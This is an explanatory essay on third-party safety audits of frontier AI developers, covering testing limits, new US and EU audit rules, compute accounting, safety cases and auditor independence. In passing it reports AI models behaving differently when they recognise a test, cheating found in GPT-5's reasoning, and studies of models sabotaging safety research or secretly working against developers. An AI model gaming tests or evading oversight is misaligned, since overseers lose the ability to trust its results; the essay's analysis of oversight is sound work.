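In August 2025, the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expected outsiders to confirm a company's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacked (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). For example, a biologist could judge whether a test about biological weapons measures the skills needed to build them or only general knowledge of microbiology. The forum saw this work as complementing internal safety teams, not replacing them.

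The forum also gave practical reasons for limiting outside checks. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power, and the evaluator may need trade secrets to repeat them exactly. A model can also give different answers to the same question. Few organisations were qualified to run the tests, and without technical standards, their results were hard to compare.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the forum that assessors are scarce and standards immature. They disagree mainly about who decides what to examine. The forum wants developers to bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company and change the scope if they find a problem. They describe an auditor who correctly finds a company's main product safe but misses a riskier model that only its staff use. If an audit is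 meant to reveal what a developer has overlooked or hidden, the developer can't be the only one choosing the tests, even though it may know best which ones are informative.

### What a clean test leaves open

Tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One working cyberattack proves that the model can write one, but if the model fails, the evaluator may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

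An auditor who checks the answers to 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that the system gives harmful answers to no more than about one in 1,000 such requests (the statistical "rule of three"). A system that receives ten million such requests a day could still give about 10,000 harmful answers daily. The sample tells the auditor even less about how the system responds to attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random.

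In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The researchers found no confirmed instances, which is reassuring only about the situations they tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's abilities and tests, includes a similar caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

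Audit results also become outdated as companies change their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that findings should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

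Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company may report good scores on tests of its model's behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Auditors can still check facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, but they cannot yet give a well-founded opinion on the overall risk.

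### Can experts agree on what good safety work looks like?

When tests are inconclusive, auditors have to use their judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree on a related task, choosing the better of two research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

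Before the discussion, researchers agreed on an estimated 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Even on these clearer cases, they estimated human agreement at 77%. The estimate is rough because they often had to combine scores from two people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

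AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, and Baig and colleagues tested several models, so the top score could be partly luck. But Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, which would be very unlikely by chance. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

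Judging a research proposal differs from auditing a company, so the study is only indirect evidence about auditors. Still, it suggests that one expert's opinion of a safety argument is a weak basis for assurance, and that experts should discuss their disagreements before they sign off. It is also a reason not to let AI models weigh such arguments alone, though auditors may need the models to read large numbers of documents. Using a model to search for examples of cheating is safer, because a person can look at each one. METR had an AI model do this with GPT-5's written reasoning, and it found many cases.

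## What do the new AI audit laws and pledges require?

METR could examine AI companies only with their permission. Illinois has passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and California is setting up a list of approved auditors for companies that want to hire one. In all three cases the company can choose and pay the auditor.

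### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on the most powerful AI models, but only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The law defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. A company needs an audit if it trains such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. The audit doesn't cover models trained with fewer operations, even if they are just as dangerous.

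From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it handles models that only its own staff use. The company decides what to promise on each topic.

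The auditor checks whether the company complied with this part of the law, which mostly means checking whether it kept its own promises. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for bioweapons knowledge before any employee uses it, and another promises "appropriate testing at suitable times". An auditor can catch the first company breaking its promise but could hardly ever fault the second. The law also fines companies that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. Under the IAASB's rules for assurance, a promise as vague as the second would not qualify as a criterion.

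The auditor's job may be broader than this, because the same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. To check compliance with this rule, an auditor will have to compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's risk report. The audit does not cover the rules on reporting serious incidents or protecting whistleblowers, which are in other parts of the law.

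### What the Illinois auditor can see and must report

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has agreed on any for AI safety. Krywko warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists, though it might struggle to judge their work.

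Under the Illinois law, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules are useful but would have done little about Andersen, which got its fee whatever it reported and had more to lose from upsetting its client. The law doesn't limit how many years an auditor may serve or stop a company from replacing one that was too critical. It also doesn't expressly ban auditors from selling the company other services, although a court might decide that a large consulting contract is a financial interest.

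The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The law does not explicitly mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. The company may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for secrets that could help a hostile government, but they could leave few working papers for anyone who later wants to check the audit, as PCAOB inspectors check financial audits.

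The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The law doesn't define substantial compliance. If a company tested nine of its ten new models as promised and skipped the tenth, one auditor might call this substantial compliance, while another might disagree because the tenth model was the most important. Both would probably have to report the missed test as a material deviation, so readers could form their own view. The law also doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work.

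### Who gets to read it?

The company receives the full report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if those officials ask for the auditor's report, the law entitles them only to a version "with redactions".

The company may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, but officials who can't see the redacted text will find it hard to tell whether the justification is honest. The company must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could perhaps obtain it in a lawsuit. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from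 freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some.

A company that skips the audit, breaks its framework or makes a forbidden statement can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels costs $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be less than the price of a thorough one. Bad publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine would. The law contains no penalty for a careless auditor.

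### California's approved auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first creates *independent verification organizations*, auditors that the state has recognised as competent to assess AI risks. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what qualifies them and when they lose their status. The auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result.

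The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no company has to use an auditor. Legislators also removed most of the reward for volunteering. In the first version on AI, a developer sued over harm from a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence. A later version let the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the law as passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to how an American court treated compliance with accounting rules in 1969. This avoids giving companies legal protection for hiring a lenient auditor, but it also gives them less reason to hire any auditor.

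Legislators also narrowed what the auditors assess. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. These are easier to audit, but Michael Power warned about this shift from auditing performance to auditing the system for controlling performance.

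The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct audits of this kind in California without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final law does not include this ban. People can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board already regulates them.

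The register will give a public body the power to stop AI auditors from working. Illinois has no such body. But an agency that waits for complaints will learn only about misconduct that someone noticed. The register also doesn't have to open until Illinois has required audits for a year.

A Virginia law, HB 797, required a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

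### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have. These are controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

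The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control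 Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls it "nonbinding".

The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. This could work well if the auditors help expose weak standards early. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later judge its own work, as Andersen did at Enron.

The accord also does not say who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors.

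Anthropic's arrangements show why the definition matters. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is Accenture, which also helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

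More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed stricter conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture would struggle to meet the second condition because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. The forum represents evaluators, some of whom may compete with Accenture for this work. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks the more basic question of whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

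### Federal and European rules

No federal law requires AI companies to have safety audits. The most ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in June 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the draft would "dramatically expand" the Illinois idea. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would need an independent audit every six months, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, states could not for three years regulate how companies develop AI, though they could still regulate its use.

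That freeze could suspend the Illinois audits before they begin. DLA Piper notes that the draft's main requirements for developers would expire after three years. If Congress did not renew them, there could be no compulsory audits in the country until the states acted again. Illinois lets a company comply with a federal law instead of the state one if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least as strict.

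The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but does not require them to hire outside evaluators. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it obeys the act.

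Unlike the Illinois authorities, the Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. These evaluations resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What happened when New York City required audits

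Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain AI hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios* for sex, race and ethnicity. If the software recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

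Few employers published anything. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers software only if its score largely decides the outcome, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and an outsider cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because they could not tell whether employers that posted nothing were obeying the law or evading it.

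Employers also have reasons to stay quiet. The first fine is at most $500, while a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.75 in a discrimination lawsuit. In *Auditing Work*, also from 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of hiring software so much that most companies considered themselves exempt. The auditors they interviewed also had trouble getting data from employers and software makers.

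The city did little to find offenders. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and those who want to complain may not reach the right office. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% were sent to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

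Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its law applies to companies based on their revenue and computing power, which are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relies on a score. Only a handful of companies will qualify, so the attorney general will notice a missing report. A poor audit will be harder to spot, and New York offers little evidence about audit quality because so few audits appeared there.

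### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What the auditor vouches for | Who picks and pays | Who sees the full report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules | The company | The company; the state gets a redacted copy | Nobody specified |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company's internal controls for complying with state law | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | A state agency, which can investigate and remove auditors |
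| White House accord | The company's safety controls work | The company | A committee of the company's board | Nobody specified |
| EU code of practice | The results of the evaluator's own tests of a model | The company; the AI Office can also appoint experts | The company and, subject to confidentiality, the AI Office | No regular inspector, but the AI Office can run its own tests |
| New York City Local Law 144 | How often software selects people from different groups | The employer or the software maker | Whoever commissioned it; the public gets a summary | Nobody specified; the city enforces the law against employers |

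Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of these schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. Only California's gives a public body clear power over the auditors, and even it doesn't require regular inspections of their files like those the PCAOB carries out.

### Supporters and critics

Most of the planned AI audits have not happened yet, but the expectation gap already appears in arguments for them. The most confident supporters compare AI audits with financial ones. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that suggested wording for the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, argues that audits assure investors that the quarterly accounts of Apple and IBM are true. But auditors only review quarterly accounts, which gives limited assurance. The coalition also cites Andersen as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but Andersen collapsed because of its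 conviction over the shredding of documents.

Other supporters make more modest claims. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Fathom, which backed SB 813, promoted voluntary testing panels in several states. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, told CIO Dive that AI needs more oversight as the public learns about its risks. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that companies lack, but that building tests that measure what assessors want to know is "notoriously difficult".

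Accounting firms see a market in AI audits. EY, which sells assurance, has published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which encourages directors to oversee AI more actively. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute now offers, with the certifier AIUC, a standard examination of controls combined with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Firms like these know how to gather evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but they profit when boards and legislators decide that an audit is necessary.

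The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative told legislators that without objective standards, a register would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. This worry is reasonable, because people who don't know how little registration requires may take a registration number as a guarantee of quality.

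Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because auditors have little reason to agree on any until someone needs their reports. Congress didn't wait for standards before requiring financial audits of companies that sold shares to the public. It passed those laws in 1933 and 1934, several years before American auditors had to confirm the debts that customers owed a company.

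## Which methods from the older professions work for AI audits?

When Congress required financial audits in the 1930s, accountants had long known how to count stock and match invoices. AI auditors have no such routine yet, so they will have to borrow methods from other professions. Each method depends on a condition that holds in its own field but may not hold at an AI company.

| Method | What it depends on | Do AI companies meet the condition? |
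|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A complete list and a sensible unit | Partly, for stored prompts and logged computing |
| Material accountancy | An essential ingredient that is hard to hide | Partly, for computing power, but less so every year |
| Process assurance | Evidence that the process produces safe products | Not yet |
| Safety cases | A reviewer who can reject them | OpenAI's guidelines give its own executives this power, but not outsiders |
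| Reliance on company staff | Protection for people who object | Doubtful |
| Graded conclusions | Honest wording | Yes, if the auditor controls the wording |

### What would an AI auditor sample?

An auditor who wants to sample prompts has to start from the company's records, which have deliberate gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic offer "zero data retention", under which they do not store a customer's prompts, so a sample of stored conversations contains nothing from these customers.

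Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a partial remedy in which the company would compute a *hash* of each exchange, a short code that identifies the text without revealing it. The auditor would pick hashes at random, and the company would keep only the exchanges behind them. Storing usage data adds roughly 0.01% to the cost of running a model, so the main obstacle is privacy. The auditor could rerun a selected prompt to check that the answer came from the model the company named. But if the company knew before answering which exchanges the auditor would pick, it could handle those differently.

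Choosing what to count as one unit is harder. One prompt may ask for a recipe, while another starts an AI agent that works for two days and launches twenty more agents. An auditor who counts each prompt as one item repeats the mistake of giving a $50 invoice the same weight as a $500,000 one. Training runs are no better as a unit, since a company can split one run into ten.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid this by counting GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). They want to verify whether companies have slowed the development of more capable models. Each company would log every job, including which agent started it, and every two weeks it might publish how much computing it used for each purpose. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not making models more capable. A project's chance of selection would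 be proportional to the computing it used, as in monetary-unit sampling.

If the company had misclassified 10% of that computing, 30 selections would have a 96% chance of including some of it. At 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise a misclassified project, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of research that makes models more capable.

### Accounting for computing power

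If a company leaves a training run out of its log, no sample of the log will reveal it. Researchers have therefore proposed *compute accounting*, which resembles how nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. The auditor adds up the computing that the company can explain and compares the total with what its chips could have done. If little is left over, the company cannot have used those chips to train a large secret model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a verified receipt for each job, and the receipts would have to add up to a data centre's full capacity.

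This method works better for computing power than for the other inputs to AI. Datasets and algorithms take up little physical space, as Baker and colleagues point out, whereas thousands of advanced chips need a large building and a lot of electricity.

A simpler version relies on ordinary business records. Under a proposal in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), companies that rent out chips would use their logs and bills to calculate each customer's computing, and report it twice a year to the US Commerce Department or accredited auditors. The formula is:

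operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for a year, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The total is about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. For these chips, 6% is about 7.6 × 10^25 operations, or three-quarters of the number a model needs to count as a frontier model in Illinois. A small percentage error can therefore hide a dangerous amount of computation, just as it can hide a dangerous amount of nuclear material at a reprocessing plant.

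Honest companies will have discrepancies too. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An honest company will look suspicious if the auditor makes no allowance for this, but too large an allowance lets a dishonest company pass off a secret run as repeated calculations.

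Baker and colleagues also borrow the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Even perfect accounts for the declared data centres would not reveal a hidden one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how far records of a country's electricity use could limit the computing hidden there, but excludes data centres that generate their own power. This method would help governments verify a treaty. The auditor of a single company could compare its list of data centres with its electricity bills and chip purchases, much as a financial auditor checks later payments for unrecorded debts.

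Most of this is still a plan. Baker and colleagues found that many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Anthropic has made a start by publishing how it divides its computing power, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures.

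### Why computing thresholds go out of date

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years at the lowest rate, and about 5 × 10^20 at the highest. Auditors would have to search for smaller and smaller training runs, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on chips that nobody monitors.

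The Illinois threshold may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Illinois requires audits only for models that took more than that, so many of Anthropic's recent models could fall outside the law. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called this "really bad news" for treaties that depend on verifying computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more. If so, Anthropic would still need an audit.

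Total training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer can have a finished model use more compute on each answer, or build a new model cheaply by copying the abilities of an existing one. Adapting a model to a new task typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its initial training.

However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting computing may also slow gains in efficiency, because researchers need computing to discover more efficient methods. That could keep thresholds useful for longer, but they would still have to fall as methods improved.

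OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan is interested but sees drawbacks. A limit on loss would remain more reliable as training became more efficient, because loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it. But it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

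### Processes and safety cases

Aviation regulators judge software by how engineers wrote it, and they can at least cite that software's good safety record to support the method. The most capable AI models have no comparable record. Nobody writes their behaviour line by line either, so an auditor can't trace it back to written requirements.

Under OpenAI's guidelines for training new models, staff should check training data, repair flawed exercises and watch for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence of how much they reduce the chance of a dangerous model. For now, an auditor can report that staff took them, but not that they made the model safe.

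The guidelines form part of *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

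A safety case is only useful if someone can challenge and reject it. Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague of the person who wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all training that relies on that case.

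As described, this is much better than the Nimrod review, in which the independent adviser approved the safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and has reasons to want the next model. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument, but they can't stop the training. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes on OpenAI's behalf that the company has slowed or stopped work for safety reasons before. Outsiders could judge the review better if OpenAI published how many safety cases its leaders had rejected, and why.

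### Will company staff speak up?

AI auditors will rely on employees as much as the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might notice a false declaration. They suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office the verifier controls. If every visit is the same length, managers can't tell who reported something. This needs no new technology, but how well it works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

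In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its work on safety cases, and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of an incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that they had followed the company's norms, that they had not been the source of a leak to the press, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Koch argued that the firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

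The letter gives one side of the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees less willing to talk to an auditor if they don't know which rule their colleagues broke. Auditors should ask staff privately whether they feel able to object, as the FAA's expert panel did at Boeing, and trust interviews less if fear is widespread.

### Saying how much the auditor could see

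AI auditors could adopt graded conclusions now. The IAEA distinguishes between "all nuclear material" and "declared nuclear material", and an AI auditor could likewise distinguish between all of a company's models and those the company chose to show. METR did something similar when it listed the evidence about Anthropic that it could not discuss.

An auditor and the company it assesses may also disagree about the scope of the assessment. Six evaluators from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, were to spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's head of research has since complained that OpenAI reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Apollo is right, it can still do useful work, but its conclusion should cover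 only that part of the training.

Auditors also need a way to respond to findings that are suspicious but inconclusive. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the doubtful area more closely, and then demand wider access. In extreme cases, the verifier could ask the company to switch off some of its computers during the investigation. A private auditor cannot enforce such a pause, but can withhold a clean report, as a financial auditor does when a client refuses access.

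### Who should pay and inspect AI auditors?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Deborah Raji and three co-authors, was an early paper to argue that the design of AI audits should be taken as seriously as the tests themselves. Raji and her colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account and that outsiders also needed effective ways to take part. Since then, several companies have let outside evaluators in, but they still largely decide whom to admit and what to show them.

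*Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors, and to the alternatives. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties, and they want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm. They would also require a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

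Gujarat assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool. AI companies could afford this, since a $1 million audit would cost even the smallest company that Illinois covers only about 0.2% of its revenue. The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem. If only four firms were qualified and two were excluded because they had recently worked for the company, only two would be left to choose from. An auditor who moved from one rival to another would also learn both companies' secrets. Assignments lasting several years would make this less frequent, but the auditor might become too friendly with the company.

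Insurers might also demand audits before they cover an AI company. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require leading developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. This could work well for ordinary losses, such as those caused by a faulty medical chatbot, but it would do less for catastrophes that cost far more than the policy covers.

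Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The changes at the PCAOB since 2025 show that political supervisors can weaken such a body.

### Does the comparison with older professions hold?

Critics point out that AI has nothing like accounting's rules for judging whether a figure is correct. Supporters reply that accounting also began without such rules. American auditors had to start confirming customers' debts after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, and Congress created the PCAOB after Enron. This history is only partly reassuring, because investors lost money while accountants learned from their failures, and a failure in AI safety could kill people.

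California's 2025 law on advanced AI is meant to help the state learn how to regulate without waiting for a disaster. It lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which the state can use to write better rules, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. They think the state still needs stronger evaluators.

There are also few experts without ties to the companies. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, was a founding member of Apollo, which is now assessing OpenAI. One person who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one who advised on it has joined OpenAI. None of this implies misconduct. People who have worked at these companies know where to look, and strict independence rules would exclude many of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia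 or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise, which would let an independent firm supervise specialists with closer ties.

Another objection is that AI products change too fast for an annual audit. A company's accounts also change daily, but a balance sheet describes a fixed date. People use an AI audit to decide whether to trust next month's model. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the product continuously. This works well for changes that software can detect, but less well for a new ability that nobody has thought to test for.

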